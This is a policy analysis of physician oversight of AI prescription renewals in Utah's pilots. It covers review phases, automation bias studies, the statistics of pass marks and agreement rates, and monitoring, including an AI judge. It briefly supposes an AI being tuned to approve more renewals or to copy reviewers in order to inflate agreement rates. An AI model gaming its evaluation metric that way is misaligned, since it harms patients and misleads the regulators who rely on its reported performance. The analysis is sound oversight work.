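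## How clinicians supervise the decisions of others

If the AI approves an unsafe prescription renewal and nobody questions it, the case is not escalated, so clinicians have to review approvals too. Utah's prescribing pilots start with a physician reviewing every decision and reduce that review in stages.

### Before the tablets or after them

In prior review, a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect. Suppose the woman in rural Utah tells the AI that she seasons her food with a potassium-based salt substitute, and the AI renews her lisinopril anyway. A physician who reads the conversation can stop the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. But the woman has to wait for that physician, and on a Sunday night the wait could be much longer than the AI's interview.

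In retrospective review, a clinician checks each decision after it has taken effect. The physician may spot the same mistake, but by then our patient may have 90 tablets at home, and someone has to reach her by phone. Whether the review protects her depends on how soon it happens and how quickly the drug does harm. Potassium usually builds up over days or weeks, so a review the next morning would probably be soon enough, but it could be too late for someone who is bleeding while taking apixaban.

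In sampled review, a clinician checks a fraction of the decisions after they have been made. This does very little for any individual patient. If a company renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are unsafe, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. Sampling is better at finding faults that recur. If the AI never asks about salt substitutes, one bad case in the sample can lead the company to add the question for everyone.

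### What states require of human prescribers

When a nurse practitioner must have a written collaborative agreement with a physician, the agreement usually sets out what the nurse practitioner may prescribe, when to consult the physician and how the physician will review the nurse practitioner's work. Some states also set the amount of review by law.

Missouri's rules are among the most detailed. A nurse practitioner must work for at least a month with her collaborating physician continuously present before she can work elsewhere without a physician present. After that, a physician must review at least 10% of her charts every 14 days, and at least 20% of the charts in which she prescribed a controlled substance. One physician may collaborate with no more than six full-time nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar clinicians.

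Georgia requires physicians to review more of the riskier cases. When a nurse practitioner prescribes under a protocol, the physician must review every record involving a controlled substance at least quarterly, every record with an adverse outcome within 30 days of its discovery, and at least 10% of all other records each year. Texas lets the physician and nurse practitioner decide how many charts to review, but requires them to meet monthly and generally limits each physician to seven nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

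States with independent practice require none of this, at least for nurse practitioners with some experience. Utah requires physician assistants to collaborate with a more experienced clinician until they have practised for 10,000 hours, or about five years full time.

Almost all of this supervision happens after the patient has the drug. Even in Missouri, a physician can leave nine out of ten charts unread. States accept this because nurse practitioners have already trained under supervision and passed examinations. In the pilot's first phase, Doctronic patients get a closer check on their renewals than most patients of supervised nurse practitioners do.

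Economists have studied what happens when states drop their supervision rules for nurse practitioners. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Morris Kleiner and colleagues, found that the price of a well-child visit was 3 to 16% lower where nurse practitioners had more independence, with no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (2019), by Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell, examined prescribing. After states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently, people reported better mental health, and deaths related to mental health, including suicides, fell. The improvement was concentrated in areas with few psychiatrists.

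Some evidence favors supervision. M. James Lozada and colleagues (2020) found in 2015 Medicare data that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more than 20 times as likely to overprescribe opioids in states with independent prescribing as in restricted states. But the data cover only one year, and some restricted states barred these clinicians from prescribing the strongest opioids. Those bans limit scope of practice rather than require supervision, so the study may show little about supervision.

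None of this research isolates the effect of chart review, because a state that grants nurse practitioners independence removes several requirements at the same time: the written agreement, the chart reviews, the limit on how many nurse practitioners a physician can supervise, and the fee that many pay their collaborating physician. The benefits may come mostly from nurse practitioners being able to work where there are few doctors. These studies make it hard to argue that supervising experienced nurse practitioners prevents a great deal of harm, but Utah cannot use them to estimate how many mistakes a physician catches by reading one chart in ten.

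### The review phases in Utah

Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health all move from prior review to retrospective review and then to sampling, though published accounts of the details differ:

| Pilot and source | Prior review | Retrospective review of every case | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, signed contract | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
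| Legion, state summary | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla, state FAQ | Every prescription, by two physicians | Weekly | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |
| Nolla, press report | First 100 patients, by a physician | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Each company also has to meet performance requirements before it moves on.

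The most important disagreement between sources is over how many cases physicians review in Doctronic's second phase. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample. Under the signed contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must review every decision for 1,000 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter to the medical board supports the contract. It describes clinician review "soon after the prescription is issued" in phase two and random sampling only in phase three. The Office's director can amend the company's proposal in writing, so the plan could have changed since, but the Office's FAQ doesn't list such a change among its contract changes. The 10% figure probably belongs to the third phase, so a physician should still review each second-phase patient's case, though only after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy.

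The contract does not set a deadline for that reading. If it happens five weeks after a 30-day renewal, the patient will have finished the tablets. The contract also does not specify what the physician must do on finding a mistake, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises on its pilot web page that Doctronic doctors will follow up with patients "as needed". For the third phase, the contract does not require that cases be selected at random or that a physician review them. The company could meet its 5% review requirement by choosing easy cases, unless the Office holds it to the random sampling described in the April letter.

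In January, Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the contract at that time required only 250 patients across all drugs for the first phase. The Office has since adopted something close to what the magazine described. Each medication group now moves to the second phase separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the Office approves.

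This change keeps less commonly renewed drugs under prior review longer, but it has two weaknesses. First, the formulary puts aspirin and apixaban in the same class. If the medication groups follow those classes, 250 aspirin renewals could end prior review for apixaban. Second, the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately to renew a second drug, and sometimes a third. So 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

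Bruce reported that a physician approves each Nolla prescription for the first 100 patients. According to the Office's FAQ, two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve every prescription in the first stage. The accounts may not conflict, since "a physician" could be loose wording. Two is the better reading because the Office signed the agreement, but its FAQ describes care pathway pilots in general. Nolla's contract binds the company to the safety protocol in its proposal, and that protocol would prevail over either summary.

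None of the published plans has an equivalent of Missouri's limit of six clinicians per physician. A limit on the number of people supervised makes little sense for software that can process thousands of renewals a day, but a limit on how many cases a physician may review in an hour could serve the same purpose. A physician reviewing 60 cases an hour would have one minute per case for the checks Doctronic's contract requires: whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history and screened properly for drug interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms.

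### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Prior review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the mistake. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which is known as automation bias. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that it affects doctors who check AI output.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested a task very similar to Doctronic's first phase. They gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox of patient messages with replies drafted by AI. The physicians could edit each draft, send it as it was or write their own reply. The researchers had put errors in four drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited.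 The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

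The trial compared doctors who received bad advice with doctors who received good advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much the good advice helped. The result still matters for Utah because these doctors had trained for the task and yet did worse when the AI was wrong. Doctronic's contract requires special training for the physicians who handle pharmacists' concerns, but the trial suggests that training alone will not make a reviewer reliable.

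Reviewers in a working service may do worse than those in these experiments, because serious mistakes should be much rarer. A physician who has seen 200 good renewals in a row is unlikely to read the next one with much suspicion. Airport screeners have a similar problem, so some agencies insert false images of weapons into the X-rays they review. This keeps the screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Utah could insert test cases with known errors into the physicians' queue. Without such a test, a high agreement rate could mean either that the AI is good or that the reviewers approve nearly everything.

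*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a Google study, gives a more favourable picture of AI under supervision. Elahe Vedadi and colleagues had an AI interview actors playing patients by text in 60 scenarios. The AI could not give individual medical advice. It prepared a summary, a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and a draft message to the patient, and a primary care physician then edited these and decided what to send. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Evaluators rated the AI's interviews and proposals more highly, and the combination of AI and supervising physician led to better decisions. Supervising the AI also took physicians less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research.

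Supervisors in this study reviewed cases after the interview but before the patient received any diagnosis or treatment. The study therefore supports reviewing a well-prepared case in advance, but provides no evidence that a physician can safely check prescriptions after patients have them. The human clinicians also worked under unfamiliar restrictions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Unlike Biro and Qazi, the researchers did not plant errors to see whether supervisors would find them.

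Nolla's second reviewer should help, but perhaps less than patients would expect. If each physician missed two-thirds of the errors, as in Biro's simulation, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 44% of the errors. In practice they will often miss the same errors, because they see the same photographs and answers. If the photographs make rosacea look like acne, both may approve the wrong cream. The second opinion would be more independent if each physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, but this would take longer.

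### Reviewers who work for the company

Doctronic's own physicians review its AI. In the first five months, they endorsed 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. Doctronic also reported that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

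The second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Some of the first reviewers' doubts were probably excessive, as Doctronic suggests, but some of the approvals in the 91% were probably too lenient, and no second physician checked those. The 91% is the better measure of how often a single reviewer accepts the AI's decision.

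According to the Office's web page, Doctronic also used a published scale to rate the risk in cases where its physicians and its AI disagreed, and none of the reported cases rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". A published scale makes it harder for the company to play down a mistake, but someone still has to apply the scale to each case.

Doctronic's physicians have a conflict of interest beyond the financial ties common in ordinary supervision, where a nurse practitioner may pay the doctor who reviews her charts. Their judgments help the state decide whether the AI can operate with less review, and their employer would benefit if it could. A physician who sends back many renewals delays that decision and slows the service. These physicians may still be honest, since they have licences to protect and a company that hides a dangerous fault can expect lawsuits.

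The Office has started an independent review of the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported. For the review to address this problem, physicians with no connection to Doctronic would need to judge a random set of cases without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The set would have to include renewals that the company's physicians approved, because nobody has checked those.

### Does every renewal need a physician?

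In a June letter to Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to oppose AI prescription renewals without prior physician approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. It argued that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It asked for research on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

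In its letter, the College also warns about automation bias. If doctors defer to the AI, the College's own remedy of requiring a doctor to approve every renewal protects patients less than the College implies. A reviewer who caught only a third of the mistakes would still be better for patients than no reviewer, but the state would need to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch before relying on them as a safeguard.

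John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI could transform medicine for the better but "without physician input it also poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Raymond, in *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. He did not define physician input in that statement, and it could mean approving each renewal or writing the rules that the AI follows. The association has campaigned for years against independent practice by nurse practitioners, and its members stand to lose work if AI takes over renewals. Its claims should therefore be examined carefully, though they may still be right.

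Supporters of the pilots reply that having clinicians review every decision would remove the pilots' benefit. Doctronic emphasizes the doses patients miss while waiting for approval, according to Medical Economics. In its summary of the Legion agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also cites the time clinicians would save, and estimates that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

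This reply combines two benefits, a shorter wait for patients and less work for doctors. Patients could still get much of the first benefit if a physician reviewed renewals before they were issued. Our patient needs only a few minutes from any Utah-licensed physician working for Doctronic, not an appointment with her own doctor. If the company has enough physicians on duty, she could have her renewal the same day, though she would wait longer at night or when many requests arrive at once.

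Physicians save much more time by reviewing fewer renewals than by reviewing them later. Suppose a physician spends two minutes on each renewal and the company handles 10,000 a month. Reviewing all of them takes about 333 hours a month, whether the physician reads them before or after they go to the pharmacy. Moving from prior to retrospective review therefore makes the service faster but saves no physician time. Reviewing a 10% sample would take about 33 hours.

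Having a physician review every renewal could also raise the price. In January, Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics, and offering free video visits to patients whose requests the AI did not clear. If a physician costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review costs $5, more than the whole fee. The company could charge more, and $10 would still be less than many patients pay for a clinic visit. But universal review would make it harder to keep the price low for uninsured patients, who may have the most to gain.

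The argument about access is therefore stronger against permanent review of every renewal than against prior review of selected drugs. For a stable patient on a steroid nasal spray for allergies, a physician's approval adds cost and probably prevents very little harm. For a patient on apixaban, a review after the renewal may come too late. Utah could keep prior review for drugs like apixaban and review only a sample of the safest renewals. Georgia already varies the amount of review by risk for human prescribers, though only after they have prescribed.

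## How much evidence justifies less review

In Utah, a company can reduce physician review only after its AI has performed well under that review. States have long made new human prescribers earn independence too, but most base it on time in practice, while Utah relies mainly on how often doctors agree with the AI.

### How people earn independence

A new nurse practitioner in Minnesota must work for 2,080 hours, about a year full time, under a collaborative agreement before she can practise alone. Connecticut requires three years and at least 2,000 hours. Illinois requires 4,000 hours, plus 250 hours of further education or training. None of these states sets a maximum error rate, and the requirements seem to reflect politics more than research. Virginia, for example, required five years from 2018, two from 2021, five again from 2022 and three from 2024.

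New Mexico assesses more directly how well psychologists prescribe. After coursework, a national examination and a practicum with at least 100 patients, a psychologist receives a conditional certificate and prescribes under a physician's supervision for two years. To prescribe independently after that, she must obtain her supervisor's certification and pass an independent peer review.

At two patients an hour, the nurse practitioner in Minnesota would have about 4,000 appointments in her supervised year, and she would find out how some of her decisions turned out. If she renewed lisinopril without checking a patient's potassium, she might see the abnormal result a few months later. An AI could process 250 renewals in a day, before any of those patients had started the new supply. None of Utah's published pass marks includes a minimum period of follow-up, so a company could meet them before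 slow harms such as kidney damage had time to appear.

In another respect, Utah requires more of some AI systems than states require of people. No state requires a nurse practitioner to show that physicians agree with 98% of her decisions, and many good ones might fail that test. But she has already qualified before those hours begin. The AI has no comparable qualification, so the state has to learn more from the trial.

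### What each company must achieve

| Pilot and stage | Cases reviewed | Result needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, signed contract | First 250 patients | Several measures, with no numbers |
| Doctronic, later rule | 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | The Office's approval, with no published number |
| Legion Health, before supply | First 250 requests | Agreement above 98% |
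| Legion Health, after supply | Next 1,000 requests | Agreement above 99% |
| Nolla Health, before supply | "Hundreds of cases" | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |

The Doctronic contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists three measures for the first phase: the share of eligible requests that the AI approves unchanged, the agreement rate, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. Only the agreement rate provides much evidence about safety. The contract provides for sharing the results with the medical board but does not specify what result would be good enough.

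In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" and that a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance. Doctronic's benchmark has no number, so no result would automatically stop it from advancing, though the Office can still refuse. This discretion has some value because officials can give one dangerous error more weight than ten trivial ones. But the medical board cannot tell beforehand what would count as failure, and officials could set the standard after seeing the results.

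The Office did make one requirement stricter by applying the 250-prescription requirement to each medication group separately. A state spokesperson had already described this rule to MedPage Today (2026) in April.

Doctronic's formulary has at least nine classes. If the medication groups match them, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced, which is a large improvement. There will still be little evidence on individual drugs. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug. Common drugs such as lisinopril and atorvastatin will probably account for most of those prescriptions. Sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, might not be prescribed in the sample, but it would still advance with the rest of its class.

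The strength of Nolla's rule on missed hard stops depends on how many patients had a reason to stop. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another excluded condition, and the AI catches all of them. An AI that normally misses a quarter of such patients would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. The Office should therefore publish both the number of patients with hard stops and the number missed.

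### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the Office published a data sheet on the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second approved | 4 |
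| AI recommended renewal and neither physician approved | 2 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The AI therefore recommended 72 renewals and escalated 28 cases. The information the first physician wanted could be a confirmatory laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. At a rate of two in 100, if Doctronic handled 10,000 requests a month, the AI would recommend about 200 renewals that neither physician would approve.

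Doctronic's AI predicts, to a useful extent, which requests a doctor would approve. Physicians accepted 91% of the renewals it recommended. They judged only 31% of its escalations overly cautious, so they would presumably have renewed those prescriptions. If the AI had recommended every renewal, the first physician would have accepted about 74%.

The published accounts of the data sheet do not give the number of requests, so it is hard to say how reliable these percentages are. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be about 89% to 93%. No later figures appear to be public as of early December 2026, although the Office's annual report to the legislature was due by the end of November.

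The 91% figure would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's. The 97% figure, the share approved by at least one of two physicians, would pass Nolla's test but fail Legion's. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* called the results "very reasonable" and cited the 97% but not the 91%.

Counting a renewal as agreement when either physician approves it is a lenient rule. Suppose two physicians each approve 91% of renewals at random. More than 99% of renewals would get at least one approval, but only about 83% would get both. The same careless reviewers could therefore produce an agreement rate of 83%, 91% or 99%, depending on how the company counted. Doctronic's physicians were presumably not approving at random, but the example shows how much accepting either physician's approval can raise a rate like the 97% reported.

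The published figures also do not support the claim, in the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other", because the second physician saw only disputed renewals. Measuring how often physicians agree requires two of them to judge the same cases independently, including the ones that look fine. The second Doctronic physician sided with the first in only about a third of the disputed renewals, but that figure is too low as a general estimate because it excludes undisputed cases. The Office may have other data behind the claim, but it should publish them if it wants to use the comparison to justify less review.

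### The arithmetic of 250 cases

A poor system can pass by luck even when the pass mark is exact. To get above 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, a rate of 1.6%. But a system with a true disagreement rate of 4% would have four or fewer about 3% of the time, so a result of four disagreements leaves true rates of up to roughly 4% plausible.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary, the Legion agreement sets a second, harder test. It requires more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine disagreements. The table gives a system's chance of passing each test, assuming the cases are independent.

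| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing on 250 | Chance of passing on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |
| 4% | 3% | Almost none |

The larger test, of 1,000 cases, is much better at separating good systems from poor ones, but physicians carry it out after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy. A system with a 3% disagreement rate that passed the first test by luck would almost certainly fail the second, but by then patients would have received about 30 renewals that a physician disputed. If Utah ran the larger test before relaxing prior review, physicians could stop those renewals, but patients in the trial would wait longer.

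The number of attempts matters too. A system with a 3% disagreement rate has about a one in eight chance of passing the 250-case test on a single attempt, but about a one in three chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The state's summary does not mention whether Legion may try again after failing. A fair rule would allow another attempt only after the company had found and fixed the cause of the failure, and would require more cases each time.

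Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so a small trial gives less evidence about it. If a system causes no serious harm in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would get through 250 cases without serious harm about 5% of the time. The 1.2% comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of cases to estimate the highest plausible rate when no harm has occurred.

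After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Physicians were approving every renewal then, so the record shows how safe the AI and the physicians were together. If the AI had recommended a dangerous renewal and a physician had stopped it, the incident count would still have been zero. To learn how safe the AI would be alone, the state would need to know which renewals the physicians stopped and how much harm those could have caused.

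An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 cases. At 10,000 renewals a month, it would still happen about 10 times. Physicians would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and they would also have to recognise it.

These calculations assume that later patients will resemble the early ones. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" in who uses Doctronic. People who try an AI service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who come later. If so, 250 good decisions about them would be little evidence of how well Doctronic would handle an 80-year-old who takes nine drugs.

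The calculations also assume that the AI stays the same. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who is on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, warned in JAMA Health Forum that vendors may significantly change a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it received at first. If Doctronic adjusts its AI to approve more renewals, as one of its founders has suggested it could, the 91% figure will apply to a version that patients no longer use.

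### Why agreement is not correctness

The AI and the physician can have a high agreement rate and still make serious mistakes, because a patient who leaves something out can mislead them both. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board's chair, Alan Smith, raised the problem of such omissions in May.

According to the data sheet reproduced by Marginal Revolution, Doctronic arranged a telehealth appointment when the AI declined to recommend a renewal. A doctor could then ask the patient about anything that seemed odd. Patients whose renewals the AI recommended had no such appointment, although a mistake was more likely to harm them. It would be more informative to call a random sample of those patients, obtain their records and recent blood tests, and then decide whether each renewal was right.

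Disagreement with a reviewer can also count against an AI that is correct. The reviewing physician may be cautious and ask for a kidney test that no guideline requires, or may not know that the guidance has changed. If Nolla's AI declines to prescribe clindamycin alone because of bacterial resistance and the reviewer would have allowed it, the AI's agreement rate falls even though it followed the better practice. A company could then raise that rate by training the AI to copy its reviewers' bad habits.

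Agreement rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were unsafe. If 990 of 1,000 renewal requests are safe, a program that approves every request would match a perfect reviewer's decisions 99% of the time but miss all 10 unsafe requests. Doctronic's contract requires the company to report separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials, which helps, but neither rate directly measures the share of unsafe requests that the AI caught. The American College of Physicians also asked for mechanisms to report near misses. Doctronic's agreement rate would count a near miss, such as a dangerous renewal that a physician stopped, the same as a minor disagreement over paperwork.

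### Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat et al., 2025), a study whose authors include the company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. It compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the founders concluded from the results that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and that the results also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

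The study's strengths include its use of real patient cases and its expert review of cases where the AI's and the clinician's diagnoses differed. Reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of those cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and considered the rest equivalent. This is decent evidence that the AI can interview a patient by text and arrive at a reasonable diagnosis.

The 99.2% figure for treatment plans is harder to interpret. Since the diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases, the plans must have aligned despite different diagnoses in at least 18% of all cases. This can happen for good reasons, since a doctor may recommend rest and fluids for either a cold or mild flu. But it also suggests that aligned plans are easy to achieve in urgent care, or that the study defined alignment loosely.

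Urgent care also requires different skills from renewing prescriptions. A patient with a sore throat has a new problem and can usually describe it herself. Our patient on lisinopril may feel well while her potassium rises, so whether to renew her prescription depends on a blood test and on what has changed over the past year. The study did not test whether the AI would notice that a long-standing drug had become dangerous. It is arguably better evidence for letting the AI start simple treatments than for letting it renew about 190 drugs, but Utah allowed Doctronic only to renew prescriptions.

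The proposal also reports no "clinical hallucinations" (invented medical facts) in 500 cases. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. This is reassuring about invented facts, but it doesn't measure how often the AI fails to ask a necessary question, such as whether the patient uses a salt substitute.

### Tests of language models on medication decisions

The British study *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, released by Oliver Normand and colleagues in December 2025, tested a task closer to renewing a prescription. A language model checked the primary care records of 277 patients for problems with their drugs, and an expert clinician judged its work. The model recognised every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who did not. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right response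 to each in only 47% of patients.

An AI that recognises problems but often proposes the wrong remedy might be safe for renewals if it sends every problem to a physician. The study therefore supports Utah's decision to bar the renewal pilots from changing doses. However, the study's model had the patient's record, which Doctronic's AI usually lacks. Most of the model's failures came from misjudging the patient's circumstances rather than from ignorance about drugs. For example, it applied a standard guideline to someone it did not suit.

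In *First, Do NOHARM*, also from December 2025, David Wu and colleagues tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Depending on the model, up to 22% of cases contained a recommendation or omission that could cause severe harm. About 77% of the errors were things a model failed to recommend. In a renewal, the equivalent would be failing to ask for an overdue kidney test. The best models were safer than the generalist physicians in the comparison, which is evidence against assuming that a doctor's decision is the safe default.

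Both studies gave the models written records. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people supply the facts. Nearly 1,300 participants in Britain received descriptions of medical situations and decided what was wrong and where to seek care. When given the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and they did no better than a comparison group who used whatever sources they liked. This was partly because people left out important details.

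Doctronic's AI asks a set series of questions, so it should get more from patients than a general chatbot that waits for them to volunteer information. The models in all three studies are also older than the best ones available in December 2026, which probably make fewer reasoning errors. But a better model cannot take a patient's potassium level into account if nobody has measured it. These studies are a reason for Utah to test the whole service with patients, including the interview and the records it obtains, and not just the model's answers to written cases.

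### A pass mark for each level of risk

For a steroid nasal spray, 250 cases with few disagreements may be enough, because a mistake will seldom do much harm before someone notices. Reducing review of apixaban renewals requires far more evidence, since one wrong renewal can be fatal. If physicians checked 3,000 apixaban renewals and found no serious errors, the state could be fairly confident that the rate of serious errors was below one in 1,000, assuming the physicians would have caught them. At two minutes per case and $150 an hour, those checks would cost about $15,000.

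A company can probably afford that, but collecting 3,000 apixaban renewals in a small state could take years. In the meantime, testers could pose as patients with known dangers. One might mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, only if the AI asked the right question. Another might take ibuprofen every day but not think of it as a medicine. A few hundred such cases would test the AI on dangerous requests far more often than ordinary use would. The test cases could not show how often real patients have those dangers, so physicians would still need to review real apixaban renewals before they reached the pharmacy.

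## Monitoring after most decisions go unreviewed

In the final stage of Doctronic's plan, the company reviews 5 to 10% of renewals each month, after patients have their tablets. If the AI renews lisinopril for the woman in rural Utah at that stage, there is at least a 90% chance that no reviewer will read the conversation, and any mistake in it would have to be found some other way. None of the prescribing pilots was publicly known to have reached that stage by early December 2026, so Utah can still change how it will monitor them.

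### What the Office can still watch

| Signal | Who produces it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in a sample | The company's physicians | Rare errors, and facts the patient never mentioned |
| Automated checks of conversations | The company's software | Facts the patient never mentioned |
| Complaints | Patients, to the company or the Office | Harm the patient has not noticed |
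| Queries about renewals | Pharmacists, to the company's physicians | Renewals that look normal |
| Adverse events | Patients and the clinicians who treat them, if they tell the company | Harm treated elsewhere |
| Hospital visits and deaths | Hospitals, insurers and state agencies | Harm that has not yet led to a hospital visit |

Most of this information reaches the Office through the company, even when someone else produces it. For example, a pharmacist with concerns about a renewal contacts a Doctronic physician, and Doctronic reports how often this happens. If the rate falls, the AI may have improved, or pharmacists may have stopped checking renewals closely.

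Patients can complain directly to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The contract published by the office requires Doctronic to tell them how before the AI discusses their prescription. A patient has nothing to complain about at that point and may not remember the address two months later. Doctronic could repeat the instructions with each renewal at almost no cost.

Doctronic also proposes having a language model review every conversation, a technique known as "LLM as a judge". The monitoring system would alert physicians to dangerous drug interactions or signs that a patient is getting worse. The automated review could catch a skipped question, which a physician reading one case in twenty would usually miss. But it works from the same conversation as the AI, so it cannot detect a salt substitute that nobody mentioned. If the company builds both systems on the same model,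 they may also make the same mistakes. The automated review would be most useful for choosing which cases physicians read, as long as physicians also read some that it had passed.

### What companies must report, and when

Every company in the programme files a monthly report. Doctronic's must include the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and trends its own doctors have noticed. The Utah Department of Commerce lists similar contents for Legion Health's reports.

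Doctronic must also send redacted excerpts from a random sample of conversations. These are probably the most useful part of the report, because officials can read them and form their own view. However, the company picks the sample. Doctronic has promised to log every decision, so the Office could ask for the full list of case numbers and choose the sample itself.

The care pathway pilots, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, have stricter duties than Doctronic, whose contract has no deadline for reporting harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the two pilots submit monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints. They must also notify the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, which returns the service to full physician review.

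A 24-hour deadline is useful only if the company finds out about the event. The deadline also gives the company a reason to interpret "severe" narrowly, and the Office does not define the word in its FAQ. An objective trigger, such as any death or unplanned hospital stay during the supply period, would be harder to dispute.

Doctronic must submit a final report on harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days after its agreement ends. If the agreement ended in October 2026, that report was due in late November. By then, a patient who received a 90-day renewal in the final week would still have had about two months of tablets left.

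### One serious error in 1,000 renewals

Suppose a company processes 1,000 renewals in a month and one contains a serious error. A random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it, and a 10% sample has a 10% chance. The reviewer must then notice it. If reviewers miss two-thirds of errors, as the physicians did in Joshua Biro's simulated inbox, the chance of finding this one falls to about 2% with the smaller sample and 3% with the larger.

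The odds improve if the same kind of error happens once a month. Over a year, a 10% sample has a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors, and a 5% sample has a 46% chance. If reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors in the sample, the chances of catching at least one are 33% and 18%.

Physicians need to read about 3,000 cases to be confident of encountering an error this rare. They reach that number after 3,000 renewals if they review every one, but only after 30,000 if they review a 10% sample. By then, about 30 patients will have received a seriously wrong renewal.

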